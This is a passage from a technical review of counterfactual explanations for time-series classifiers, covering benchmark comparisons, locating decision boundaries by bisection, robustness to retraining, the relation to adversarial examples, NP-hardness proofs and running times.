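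A similar effect probably put SETS first on multivariate distance. Including failed attempts can also distort the results, as they made Glacier's distances look misleadingly small in the comparison with soft-DTW. It is fairer to compare distances only on series that every method flipped, and to report validity next to them. In the example, A would average 2 and B would average 4 on the three easy series.

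Time-outs cause a similar distortion. Kan and colleagues left Wachter's method out of the multivariate ranking and dropped three of their 13 multivariate datasets (Heartbeat, NATOPS and EigenWorms) because at least one of the remaining methods couldn't finish. They also excluded HandOutlines, the univariate dataset with the longest series, from the results for two of the classifiers. These exclusions allowed a fair comparison among the methods that remained, but Heartbeat and NATOPS have 61 and 24 channels, and none of the ten multivariate datasets left has more than nine. The benchmark therefore gives little guidance for data with hundreds of channels, such as the supercomputer records that CoMTE was built for.

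To save time, Kan and colleagues explained at most 160 series per dataset with Wachter's method and TSEvo. This is a smaller concern because they kept the class proportions and had used Native Guide on the largest test set to check that the average results were stable at that sample size.

### Classifiers still missing from the benchmarks

All three classifiers in the 2024 benchmark are neural networks trained from scratch, and the two that Paredes Cetina and colleagues used for CONFETTI are also neural networks, both convolutional. These are not the most accurate classifiers available. *Time series classification*, a 2026 comparison by the industry research firm AIMultiple, reproduced a 2024 study's finding that HIVE-COTE 2 and the ROCKET family are the most accurate. HIVE-COTE 2 combines the predictions of several very different classifiers. ROCKET passes a series through thousands of random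 filters and fits a simple classifier to summaries of their outputs. AIMultiple also tested foundation models, which learn from large collections of series before being adapted to a particular task.

Kan and colleagues did not test classifiers such as HIVE-COTE 2 or ROCKET. Native Guide would need a different saliency map for these, and Wachter's method would have to estimate gradients for outputs that can change in jumps. Methods that only query the classifier should run without modification, but HIVE-COTE 2 is slow, which is a serious drawback when a search needs thousands of queries.

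Some individual papers cover a wider range of models. The CFWoT experiments included five kinds of classifier, and Yamaguchi and colleagues designed CELT for classifiers without gradients and for one-class models. One of TSCFEval's three benchmark modes keeps the dataset fixed and varies the classifier, so researchers could now extend the comparison to ROCKET without writing a new test framework.

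The results could well be different with another network. In the 2024 benchmark, the methods' rankings on L1, L2 and sparsity were fairly consistent across the three networks, but their rankings on validity, L-infinity and plausibility changed from one network to another.

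## What do counterfactuals reveal about the decision boundary?

The benchmark's rankings changed from one network to another partly because each network has its own decision boundary. A counterfactual gives a little evidence about where that boundary lies. If a classifier outputs Point for a series $x$ and Gun for an altered series $x'$, the class must change somewhere on the straight line between them. The distance from $x$ to the boundary is therefore at most $d(x, x')$.

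The distance from a series to its counterfactual is only an upper bound on its distance to the decision boundary, because the boundary may be closer in another direction. A failed search gives even less information. Glacier's failure to flip any GunPoint predictions in the soft-DTW comparison is not evidence that those series were far from the boundary.

### Finding the crossing by halving

Many methods return a series some way past the boundary. Anyone who can query the classifier can tighten the bound:

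1. Run the classifier on the midpoint between $x$ and $x'$.
2. If the midpoint has the original class, there is a crossing in the half nearer $x'$. If not, there is one in the half nearer $x$.
3. Repeat with that half.

Ten queries locate the boundary crossing to within 1/1024 of the line's length, and 20 locate it to within less than a millionth. The procedure needs only the classifier's predicted labels, so it works with black-box access.

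In the six-step example used earlier for window swaps, the original scores −9, the neighbour scores 2, and a positive score means Gun. A blend with a fraction $\alpha$ of the neighbour scores $-9 + 11\alpha$. The first four queries go as follows:

| Query | $\alpha$ | Score | Class | Crossing lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −3.5 | Point | 0.5 and 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.75 | Point | 0.75 and 1 |
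| 3 | 0.875 | 0.625 | Gun | 0.75 and 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.8125 | −0.0625 | Point | 0.8125 and 0.875 |

After ten queries, the crossing lies between 0.8174 and 0.8184 of the way from the original to the neighbour. The neighbour is at an L1 distance of 8 from the original, so the upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary falls from 8 to about 6.55. Repeatedly halving the line to the two-step window swap instead gives a bound of 3.6. The true minimum is 3, reached by raising the second value alone, so the crossing on the line to the neighbour, however precisely located, is more than twice as far away as the nearest one.

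Moving a counterfactual along a straight line toward the original series shrinks its L1, L2 and L-infinity distances from the original by the same factor, but the number of changed values stays the same until the counterfactual reaches the original.

The line can also cross the boundary more than once. Suppose the class changes to Gun at $\alpha = 0.2$, back to Point at 0.4 and to Gun again at 0.8. The midpoint is classified as Point, so the procedure searches the far half and finds the crossing at 0.8, missing the nearest one at 0.2. Testing a few dozen evenly spaced points first makes this less likely.

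### Other directions and other series

Raising and lowering each of a NATOPS signal's 1,224 feature points separately would test 2,448 directions, and that would still leave out every combination.

Crossing the decision boundary can require changing several channels together. Ates and colleagues used CoMTE to examine a supercomputer run that an autoencoder-based detector had labelled healthy despite a network fault. CoMTE had to replace six network channels with those from a run with heavier traffic before the detector reported an anomaly. Some of these channels count packets, and others count the smaller units that make up packets. Changing one count without the other did not change the prediction, so a search that changed only one channel at a time would not have crossed the boundary. Ates and colleagues concluded that the detector had learned that these channels rise and fall together.

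A change that moves one series across the decision boundary may not do the same for another. CoMTE's channel swaps corrected similar errors more often for some types of error than for others. When the classifier mistook an overloaded processor for a cache problem, the swaps that corrected one run also corrected all the other runs with that error. Ates and colleagues also compared the explanations of neighbouring series, dividing the change in the set of swapped channels by the distance between the series. By this measure, CoMTE's explanations changed less than those of SHAP and LIME, which score the influence of each input. The measure covers only which channels CoMTE swaps, so the boundary could still be irregular within a channel.

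Some researchers try to show the boundary as a map. *Interactive Counterfactual Generation for Univariate Time Series* (2024) uses UMAP, an algorithm that places similar series near each other on a flat plot, and colours the plot by predicted class. Users can drag a point into another region and inspect the series that the software generates for it. *Visual Explanations with Attributions and Counterfactuals on Time Series Classification* (2023) also maps the network's internal activations. In one example, a slight edit flipped the prediction. The border between the classes was visible in the maps of activations and saliency weights, but the map of the raw series hardly changed. Such maps are useful for choosing which series to examine, but a flat plot can't preserve all the distances between points with 150 dimensions, so two series on either side of a border on the map may be far from the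 real boundary.

### Testing CoMTE on classifiers with known channels

Researchers usually cannot check an explanation against what a classifier uses, because they don't know what it uses. Ates and colleagues tested CoMTE on logistic regressions they had trained, which avoids this problem because the channels those models use are known. The regression for NATOPS used nine of the 24 channels, and those for the supercomputer datasets used between five and eight of several hundred.

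CoMTE's explanations included only channels that the regressions used, but not all of them, because not every channel matters to every decision. Low coverage is also expected because CoMTE searches for a small edit and can stop as soon as the class flips.

SHAP was equally precise, but on two of the supercomputer datasets, LIME's explanations included some channels that the regression may not have used. The test can therefore show when a method's explanations include irrelevant channels, although CoMTE was almost certain to pass it. A classifier with complicated interactions between channels would be harder to explain, and the correct explanation for it is unknown.

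### The memory-leak detector

A more realistic test used a random forest that diagnoses faults in supercomputer runs from summary statistics of 839 channels. Ates and colleagues took a run that the forest had correctly identified as a memory leak, a fault in which a program keeps claiming memory without releasing it, and used CoMTE to find a change that would make the forest classify the run as healthy. CoMTE replaced two of the 839 channels.

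One of the two metrics counts the memory blocks the system allocates per second. In the leaking run it rose at regular intervals, as expected from a leak. The other counts successful requests for very large blocks. A leak doesn't have to involve such requests, and they can fail when a machine's free memory is scattered in small pieces. Ates and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too few machines with memory in that state, probably because all their test programs were short.

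SHAP listed 187 features with very similar scores for the same run. The comparison somewhat exaggerates CoMTE's advantage, because SHAP scored summary statistics, several of which can come from one channel. But SHAP also doesn't provide a cutoff for the list or show what a healthy value would be. LIME's top two features came from the same two channels that CoMTE selected, which gives some independent support for those channels.

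A counterfactual can point an engineer to a possible bias that accuracy doesn't reveal, as it did for this run, which the forest classified correctly. Confirming the suspected bias would take new runs on machines with fragmented memory.

### Training the same network twice

A counterfactual might reflect a real difference between two classes, or only a peculiarity of one trained network. Kan and colleagues tested this by training a second convolutional network with the same design and data but different random starting weights. They used four two-class datasets on which both networks were over 90% accurate, and kept only the series that both networks classified correctly. Then they gave the second network the counterfactuals made for the first.

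The table shows the percentage of counterfactuals that still worked. Where there are two numbers, the left one is a percentage of all series, including those for which the method had found no counterfactual, and the right one is a percentage of only the counterfactuals that had worked on the first network.

| Method | GunPoint | PowerCons | Strawberry | Wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 54 / 56 | 6 / 7 | 30 / 31 | 44 / 68 |
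| TSEvo | 58 | 24 | 47 | 80 |
| Native Guide | 82 | 57 | 71 | 87 |
| SETS | 72 / 88 | 26 / 67 | 54 / 64 | 55 / 99.7 |
| Nearest unlike neighbour | 100 | 100 | 99.7 | 100 |

On PowerCons, a set of electricity-use records, the second network still assigned the original class to 93% of the counterfactuals that Wachter's method found. The two networks gave the same class to all the original series and nearly all the neighbours, so their predictions differed mainly on the edited series in between, where there is little training data to determine the boundary's position.

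The counterfactuals that failed still correctly explain the first network, and an engineer about to deploy it should take them seriously, but they are poor evidence about electricity use. Someone who wants to learn how two classes differ should look for edits that change the predictions of several independently trained networks. Even these edits can mislead, because networks trained on the same data may all rely on the same flaw in it.

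Native Guide may have an advantage both because it copies real values and because it tends to go further past the boundary. Suppose retraining makes the six-step classifier subtract 9.5 instead of 9. The original is still Point, and the window swap is still Gun, though its score falls from 1 to 0.5. An edit that had only just crossed the old boundary is Point again. Kan and colleagues suspected that counterfactuals from optimisation methods lie closer to the boundary than those from copying methods, but their retraining test can't separate the effect of distance from that of realism. The test also used only one retrained network per dataset.

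### How far past the boundary?

Adding random noise to a counterfactual shows roughly how much it can change before the classifier assigns it to a different class. Chukwu and colleagues tested four methods this way on ECG200. With noise at 0.4 times the series' standard deviation, fewer than 40% of the counterfactuals from TSEvo and Native Guide kept their new class. The classifier still recognised more than 65% of the original heartbeats when the noise was three times as strong.

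If the boundary were flat and the counterfactuals lay just beyond it, about half should have stayed in the target class, since noise would push as many away from the boundary as back across it. A lower share suggests that some of them lie in narrow regions of the target class, or that noise itself makes a heartbeat look more like one of the two classes. The second explanation has some support, because a little noise raised the classifier's confidence in class 1 for counterfactuals from both methods.

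CoMTE's counterfactuals lost their class more gradually. ECG200 has only one channel, so CoMTE has to swap the entire series, which makes each counterfactual a real heartbeat from the training data.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on two synthetic datasets in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*. Their method, TimeX++ (unrelated to the TimeX that uses class averages), learns which time steps support the original prediction and penalises changes anywhere else. When they added noise to half the time steps, over 80% of the TimeX++ counterfactuals remained valid, while CONFETTI's validity fell sharply. They took CONFETTI's low average target probability (0.51, compared with 0.999 for TimeX++) as a sign that its counterfactuals lay close to the boundary.

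That closeness makes a counterfactual less useful as advice to a patient but more useful for locating the boundary. On one of the datasets, CONFETTI's average L1 distance was 0.175 and TimeX++'s was 0.231, so CONFETTI gave the tighter bound on the distance to the boundary. TimeX++ may also miss a nearby crossing if reaching it requires changing time steps outside its mask.

### Counterfactuals built to survive a new model

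Most work on counterfactuals that survive retraining uses tabular data. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) tested eight methods on four tabular datasets against eight kinds of change, including new starting weights, resampled training data and a different network design. Retraining with new starting weights changed an average of under 5% of the networks' predictions on ordinary test data across the datasets, but half of the counterfactuals from Wachter's method failed on the breast-cancer dataset, much as Kan and colleagues found.

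The table shows the percentage of valid counterfactuals that survived, averaged over all eight kinds of change, and their distance from the original (L1 divided by the MAD and averaged over the features). HELOC is a credit dataset.

| Method | Breast cancer: survived (%) | Distance | HELOC: survived (%) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 68 | 1.16 | 52 | 0.44 |
| Nearest neighbour | 95 | 1.55 | 83 | 0.86 |
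| APΔS | 59 | 0.69 | 95 | 0.36 |
| RobX, balanced | 99.9 | 1.92 | 100 | 0.96 |
| RobX, strict | 100 | 2.62 | 100 | 1.37 |

RobX adds small random changes to a candidate and checks that the target probability stays high and steady. If it doesn't, RobX moves the candidate towards a training example that passes the test. This works very well, but on HELOC it roughly doubles or triples the distance between the input and the counterfactual compared with Wachter's method, so the counterfactual gives a looser bound on the input's distance to the current boundary.

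APΔS generates counterfactuals with a statistical guarantee that they withstand small random changes to the network's weights. On the breast cancer dataset, 94% of its counterfactuals survived such changes, but only 11% survived retraining from new starting weights. The guarantee isn't meant to cover retraining, which can produce very different weights even when the predictions are similar. On HELOC, APΔS counterfactuals survived more often than those from Wachter's method and were also closer to the original, so a close counterfactual isn't necessarily fragile. Its distance past the boundary, and whether other networks have the boundary in the same place, probably matter more.

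*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) trains many plausible models and requires a counterfactual to reach a minimum average target probability across them. Raising the minimum makes the counterfactual more robust without retraining. Even this may not be enough if the model is updated continually. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (2026) reports that both ordinary and robust counterfactuals kept losing validity as the data changed, and proposes repairing old counterfactuals after each update instead of generating new ones.

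These datasets have 8 to 30 features. Two networks can differ in many more directions on a time series, so the survival rates may be lower, as Wachter's 7% on PowerCons suggests.

### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Finding one is nearly the same optimisation problem as finding a counterfactual, as Wachter and colleagues pointed out. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identified conditions under which popular counterfactual and adversarial methods are equivalent, and derived upper bounds on the distance between their solutions.

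Researchers disagree about whether counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples really differ. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) argues that they are formally equivalent and differ in whether the altered inputs mean anything to people, as income does to a loan applicant but a single pixel does not. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) stresses that their aims differ. An attacker often wants to move an input far past the decision boundary to get a confident mistake, and rarely cares whether the change is feasible.

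Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, gives a better criterion, which is that adversarial examples must be misclassified and counterfactuals need not be. A classifier that never makes a mistake therefore has no adversarial examples, but it still has counterfactuals, because there is always a closest series of the other class.

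In GunPoint, checking whether the classifier's new label is correct works well for telling adversarial examples from other counterfactuals. If a Point series gains a convincing bump at the holster and the classifier outputs Gun, the label is correct, so the series is a counterfactual but not an adversarial example. The series with the zigzag that Wachter's method put on the falling edge is probably both, because people would still label a shaky pointing gesture as Point. Some altered series have no correct label because no movement could have produced them.

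Freiesleben attributes the many mistakes classifiers make in large input spaces to the lack of training data in much of those spaces. The same lack of data makes the smallest changes unrealistic, because the closest input with a different label is usually unlike the training data, and the classifier is unreliable on such inputs.

The zigzag changes the classifier's output, which proves that the boundary is close to that series. If a sensor can produce two odd readings in a row, the zigzag also reveals a fault that could occur in use. It does not show that shaky hands distinguish gun-draws from pointing, or that the classifier usually relies on shakiness when it labels real recordings.

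A tiny change that flips the predicted class may even contain information about the data. Freiesleben reviews a theory that adversarial examples exploit patterns that predict the class in the training data but that people don't notice or use. A second network would probably learn such a pattern too, so checking whether the same change flips a retrained network is a partial test. By that standard, most of the changes that Wachter's method found on PowerCons look specific to one network, while two thirds of those on Wafer may reflect something in the data. However, a change based on a real pattern can also fail to flip the second network if it only just crosses the first network's boundary.

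### When valid counterfactuals disagree

The benchmark's four different counterfactuals for one GunPoint series are compatible, because each proves only that its edit is enough to change the class, not that the edit is necessary.

In *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2023) measured how much ten methods disagreed on 40 tabular datasets. In one example, a classifier predicted that a woman earned less than $50,000 a year, and nine of the methods found a counterfactual. Four changed her race, two changed her sex, and three changed neither. A company that wanted to hide its model's use of race or sex could publish one of those three.

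On average, 99.6% of the features were left out by at least one of the ten methods. Such a high figure is almost inevitable, because a feature is excluded from the count only if all ten methods change it. It is more informative that about 62% of the features appeared in at least one counterfactual, so someone who wanted to blame a particular feature could often find a counterfactual that changes it.

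The same kind of selection would work with time series. If a heart monitor's classifier relies on electrical interference, its maker could hide this by showing only the counterfactuals that change the shape of the heartbeat. Brughmans and colleagues consider disagreement between explanations harmless or even useful when everyone has the same goal, as doctors and patients usually do. They consider it dangerous when the person who chooses the explanation has something to gain from it. Requiring the method and distance measure to be fixed before anyone sees the results would make such selection harder.

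Counterfactuals that disagree give an engineer more data about the decision boundary. Four different counterfactuals for the same series give a boundary crossing in each of four directions. The engineer can locate each crossing by repeatedly halving the line between the original series and the counterfactual, then measure how far each crossing is from the original using the same distance metric. The smallest of these distances is the best upper bound so far on the distance from the original series to the boundary.

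## Why is the smallest change hard to compute exactly?

Any counterfactual gives an upper bound on the smallest change, but proving that a counterfactual is the closest one requires ruling out every closer series. Checking whether a single series is a valid counterfactual takes one run of the classifier. For several kinds of edit and classifier, however, researchers have proved that finding the smallest valid change is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm finds it quickly in every case.

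### What NP-hard means

In this theory, an algorithm counts as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Trying every subset of $n$ time steps takes much longer, because there are $2^n$ subsets and each extra time step doubles their number.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A Sudoku, for example, can be painstaking to solve but takes seconds to check (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*). A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Researchers usually prove that a problem is NP-hard by reduction, which means showing how to rewrite any case of a known NP-hard problem as a case of the new one. A fast algorithm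 for the new problem would then also solve the known one.

If fast algorithms exist for all these problems, then P = NP. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a December post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, describes whether P = NP as still an open question. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ.

NP-hardness doesn't imply that an exact search must take exponential time. Many researchers assumed that 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem about logical formulas with $n$ variables, takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c > 0$. In October 2026, OpenAI disproved this with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. The algorithm doesn't help in practice, because Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that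 it is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a size far beyond what any computer can store.

### Hitting Set

Two hardness proofs for time-series counterfactuals start from the Hitting Set problem, which is to choose as few elements as possible so that every set in a given collection contains at least one of them.

Suppose the sets are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {4, 5}. Element 2 hits the first two, and either 4 or 5 hits the third, so {2, 4} is a solution. No single element belongs to all three sets, so the minimum is two. The minimum is easy to find for three sets, but no known polynomial-time algorithm always finds it for hundreds of overlapping sets.

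### Tweaking a shapelet forest

The first of these proofs comes from Karlsson and colleagues' 2018 work on time series tweaking. Their classifier was a random shapelet forest, a collection of decision trees. Each internal node of a tree has a shapelet $S$ and a threshold $\theta$, and tests whether any stretch of the series is within distance $\theta$ of $S$. The forest outputs the class that most of its trees choose. The task is to find the smallest L2 change to the series that makes most trees choose the target class.

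Changing the result of one test is simple. If the series needs to contain the shapelet, the algorithm finds the closest stretch $w$ and moves it straight towards $S$ until it is just within the threshold:

$$w' = S + (\theta - \epsilon)\,\frac{w - S}{\lVert w - S \rVert_2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small margin. (The printed formula has $S - w$ in place of $w - S$, which would put the result on the far side of the shapelet.) For $S = (0, 3, 4)$, $w = (0, 0, 0)$ and $\theta = 1$, with a negligible margin, $w'$ is $(0, 2.4, 3.2)$, an L2 change of 4. If the series must not contain the shapelet, the algorithm pushes each matching stretch just outside the threshold.

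The reversible algorithm combines these edits as follows:

1. Pick a path in one of the trees that ends in the target class.
2. Go down the path from the top, editing the series wherever it fails a test.
3. Repeat for every such path in every tree, starting from the original series each time.
4. Run the whole forest on the edited series and return the closest one that switches the majority.

Later edits can overwrite earlier ones, so the series may fail a test it had already passed. The irreversible algorithm prevents this by locking each stretch after changing it. The distance from the original can then only grow along a path, so the algorithm can drop a path once its distance reaches that of the best counterfactual so far, which is called early abandoning. But a lock can also block a necessary edit, so the series may never reach the intended leaf.

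The reversible algorithm can't use early abandoning, because a later edit can bring the series back towards the original. Instead, it sorts the edited series by their distance from the original and runs the forest on the closest first. It can stop at the first one that changes the forest's majority vote, which avoided 75% of the forest runs on average.

Karlsson and colleagues tested both algorithms on 26 two-class UCR datasets with forests of 100 trees. They used the nearest training series from the other class as the baseline.

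| Data and measure | Reversible | Irreversible | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GunPoint: L2 distance | 1.98 | 1.99 | 3.70 |
| GunPoint: time steps changed (%) | 47 | 45 | 100 |
| GunPoint: seconds per series | 0.14 | 0.20 | – |
| All 26 datasets: L2 distance | 2.31 | 2.53 | 8.96 |
| All 26 datasets: time steps changed (%) | 57 | 49 | 100 |
| All 26 datasets: seconds per series | 3.6 | 6.9 | – |

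Without sorting, the reversible algorithm took 2.0 seconds on GunPoint and 25.7 on average.

Neither algorithm is exact. Each candidate comes from one path in one tree, so the search never deliberately combines edits aimed at different trees, even though changing the majority vote may require it. On the Wine dataset, the average distance was 0.51 for the reversible algorithm and 0.93 for the irreversible one, but 0.17 for the neighbour. The forest classified every Wine test series correctly, so it very probably labels those neighbours correctly too. If so, returning the neighbour would have been a change a third the size of the reversible algorithm's. The likely cause is the margin $\epsilon$, which was 1 for every dataset and much larger than the gap between neighbouring Wine series.

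### From Hitting Set to tweaking

The reduction uses series that contain only 0s and 1s. For the three sets above, start with the series (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and build one tree per set:

- Tree 1 outputs class 1 if step 1 or step 2 is 1.
- Tree 2 outputs class 1 if step 2 or step 3 is 1.
- Tree 3 outputs class 1 if step 4 or step 5 is 1.

Otherwise, each tree outputs class 0, so the forest starts at class 0. Setting step 2 to 1 switches the first two trees. They form a majority, so the smallest change that switches the forest alters one step.

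Switching the trees' majority vote corresponds to hitting at least half of the sets, not all of them. Karlsson and colleagues note that this version is also NP-hard because it is equivalent to Maximum Cover, another hard problem. The same construction works for any collection of sets, provided a tie between the trees counts as class 1. A tweak of at most $k$ steps exists exactly when $k$ elements can hit at least half of the sets, so a polynomial-time algorithm for the smallest tweak would also solve this version of Hitting Set.

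These trees test single time steps, whereas a shapelet can match anywhere in a series. For series of 0s and 1s, however, it is easy to build a shapelet that tests a single step. A shapelet as long as the series can match in only one place. If its value is 1 at step $i$ and 0.5 everywhere else, its distance from the series depends only on step $i$.

### Choosing which channels to swap

Ates and colleagues adapted the proof to CoMTE, which replaces whole channels with those of a donor series. Each series has a single time step, with every channel set to 0 in the original and 1 in the donor. Each tree outputs the target class if any channel in its set is 1, and the forest's probability for that class is the share of trees that output it. In the example, swapping channel 2 gives a probability of 2/3, and swapping channels 2 and 4 gives 1. The smallest set of swapped channels that brings the probability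 to 1 therefore solves the ordinary Hitting Set problem.

Ates and colleagues' theorem is about maximising the target probability, which is trivial in their construction because swapping every channel gives a probability of 1. The difficulty comes from using as few swaps as possible.

A NATOPS signal has 24 channels, and each can come from either the original or the donor, so one donor series gives $2^{24}$ = 16,777,216 subsets of channels to swap. CoMTE's greedy search, which makes the best single swap in each round, needs at most 24 + 23 + … + 1 = 300 queries if it drops each chosen channel from later rounds. At a millisecond per query, trying every subset would take nearly five hours, and the greedy search would take 0.3 seconds. The largest supercomputer dataset has 839 channels, which give more than $10^{252}$ subsets, while the greedy search needs at most 352,380 queries.

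An exact search takes fewer queries when only a few channels need to be swapped. It can try all single channels, then all pairs, then all triples, and stop at the first subset that changes the class. For NATOPS, which has 24 channels, this takes at most 24 + 276 + 2,024 = 2,324 queries if three swaps are enough, and it proves that no smaller subset works for that donor. Most of CoMTE's explanations used fewer than three channels, so exact search is realistic for NATOPS. With 839 channels, the same search could take 98 million queries.

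### What the greedy search guarantees

For Hitting Set, the greedy search repeatedly picks the element that hits the most remaining sets, which can miss the minimum. Suppose swapping channel A switches trees 1, 2 and 3, swapping B switches trees 4, 5 and 6, and swapping C switches trees 2, 3, 5 and 6. Swapping A and B switches all six trees, but the greedy search picks C first and must then add both A and B to switch trees 1 and 4, making three swaps instead of two.

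However, the result can't be arbitrarily bad. If $k$ elements are enough to hit all $m$ sets, at least one of them must hit $1/k$ or more of the sets that remain in any round, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After $r$ rounds, the number of sets left is at most

$$m\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^r < m\,e^{-r/k}$$

This falls below 1 once $r$ reaches $k \ln m$, so the search needs at most $k \ln m$ elements, rounded up. With 100 trees and a minimum of two swaps, it needs at most ten swaps. Ates and colleagues cite a factor of $\log_2 |U|$, where $U$ is the set of all elements, but the bound here depends on the number of sets.

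The guarantee assumes that a swap never undoes the progress of earlier swaps and never becomes more useful because of them. Many classifiers break the second assumption, including the supercomputer detector that responded only when the counts of packets and of their smaller units changed together. Ates and colleagues give no bound for CoMTE and list finding an algorithm that has one as an open problem.

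### Where the smallest change is easy to find

A hardness proof concerns the worst case. The two reductions build forests from arbitrary sets, and a forest trained on real gestures may be much easier to search. Fortnow similarly argues in Computational Complexity that even if P and NP differ, solvers may work well on the problems people care about. The two proofs also cover only particular edits, changing binary values and swapping channels, so they don't show that the smallest change is hard to find for every distance and classifier.

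For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the smallest L1 or L2 change, as in the three-step example earlier. For yes-or-no inputs, the task is to change the class by flipping as few inputs as possible. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that this takes polynomial time for a perceptron, which is a linear classifier, and for a free binary decision diagram, which resembles a decision tree whose branches can rejoin. For the diagram, an algorithm works back from the leaves and records at each node the fewest flips needed to reach the other class.

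A forest is harder because the same edit affects every tree. A hundred trees with ten leaves each have $10^{100}$ combinations of leaves, although many are impossible because their leaves have contradictory conditions. An exact method has to discard most combinations without examining them one by one. The form of the model can matter even without an ensemble. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) found a stark contrast between decision trees and decision lists, which look simpler. The paper leaves open when weighted voting might allow efficient explanations.

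### Neural networks

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* proves that finding the fewest flips that change the class is NP-complete for multilayer perceptrons. The proof reduces from Vertex Cover, the special case of Hitting Set in which every set has exactly two elements. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) shows that finding the largest change that keeps the class the same is also NP-complete for multilayer perceptrons. As with the fewest flips, the problem is easier for perceptrons and decision diagrams under standard assumptions.

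A very small network is enough to encode the three sets used above. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Take the score

$$0.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_2 - x_3) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_4 - x_5)$$

and let a positive score mean the target class. With all inputs at 0, the score is −2.5. Changing $x_2$ to 1 raises it to −0.5, and changing $x_4$ as well raises it to 0.5. The score becomes positive only when every set contains a changed input, so minimising the number of changes means solving Hitting Set.

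The difficulty depends heavily on the choice of distance. Suppose the inputs can take any value and the aim is the smallest L2 change. For this network, the series in the target class form a convex region, so the straight line between any two of them stays inside it. The search therefore can't get stuck in a local minimum, and standard optimisation finds the smallest change quickly. But minimising the number of changed inputs remains hard for networks of the same form.

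Most networks don't have such a convenient region, but an exact search is still possible if the weights are available. Each ReLU unit is either active or inactive, and once the pattern of active units is fixed, the network is linear. Finding the smallest L1 or L2 change within one pattern is therefore easy. But 100 units can have up to $2^{100}$ patterns, or about $10^{30}$, and a single convolutional layer with 128 filters has 19,200 units when it processes a GunPoint series.

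Exact solvers reduce the work with branch and bound. They fix the settings of some units, calculate a lower bound on the distance for all patterns that share those settings, and discard them all if the bound exceeds the distance to the closest counterfactual found so far. This can eliminate most patterns, but in the worst case the number left still grows exponentially with the number of units.

### Small changes without a proof

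The methods in earlier sections avoid this work by examining only some of the possible changes, such as those along the path of a single gradient search or those made by copying windows from one neighbour. Each can return a valid series close to the original, but none rules out a closer one.

For real-valued series, black-box access to the classifier isn't enough to prove that no smaller change reaches the target class. However many series somebody tests, the classifier could still assign the target class to a tiny region between them. A proof needs more information, such as the classifier's weights or a limit on how quickly its output can change.

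An exact solver can be useful even if it runs out of time, because it produces a lower bound on the smallest distance as well as a counterfactual, while a heuristic produces only a counterfactual. If the best counterfactual found is at a distance of 1.0 and the solver has ruled out everything closer than 0.8, the change is at most 25% larger than necessary.

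## How long does a counterfactual take to compute in practice?

Giving up on a proof of minimality makes the search feasible, but some methods still need minutes or hours for a single series. The time to explain $N$ series is roughly

$$T(N) = P + N\,q\,c$$

where $P$ is the preparation time, $q$ is the number of classifier queries per series and $c$ is the time per query. Preparation means work that a method does once and then reuses, such as mining shapelets or training a generator. The formula leaves out other work on each series, such as ranking an evolutionary population.

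### How each part grows

The time per query depends on the classifier and the length of the series. A convolutional network's arithmetic grows in proportion to length, but short series leave most of a graphics processor (GPU) idle, so doubling their length may hardly change the time. Length matters more for a classifier that compares series by dynamic time warping, because doubling it quadruples the number of cells in the grid computed for each comparison.

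The number of queries depends on the method. In this table, $m$ is the number of channels and $t$ the number of time steps.

| Method | Preparation | Classifier queries per series |
|---|---|---|
| Native Guide | Little | At most one per window length, so up to $t$ |
| CoMTE, greedy search | Little | Up to $m(m+1)/2$ for each donor series |
| Gradient search, backpropagation | None | One forward and one backward pass per step |
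| Gradient search, estimated gradients | None | $mt + 1$ or $2mt$ per step |
| TSEvo | Little | Population size times generations |
| SETS | Mining shapelets | At least one per channel combination tried, up to $2^m - 1$ combinations |
| Learned policy | Training an autoencoder and the policy | One, to find the current class |

Doubling TSEvo's population or its number of generations doubles the queries, whatever the length of the series.

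The running time of shapelet mining grows fastest with series length. A series of $t$ steps contains about $t^2/2$ stretches, and comparing one stretch with every position in another series takes up to about $t^2$ operations. Doubling the length can therefore multiply the work of a full search by 16. SETS avoids this by stopping at an adjustable time limit, so it searches long series less thoroughly.

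### Measured times

Kan and colleagues timed the methods in their 2024 benchmark on a server with two AMD EPYC 7763 processors, an NVIDIA RTX A5000 GPU and 256 GB of memory. They allowed one hour per counterfactual and abandoned a method on a dataset after ten time-outs in a row. The table gives the average seconds per counterfactual for FCN, a convolutional network, on the 13 multivariate datasets they first chose.

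| Dataset | Channels | Feature points | SETS | CoMTE | TSEvo | Wachter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PenDigits | 2 | 16 | 0.5 | 5.6 | 86 | 22 |
| Libras | 2 | 90 | 0.4 | 5.2 | 98 | 3.9 |
| RacketSports | 6 | 180 | 0.6 | 8.3 | 115 | 13 |
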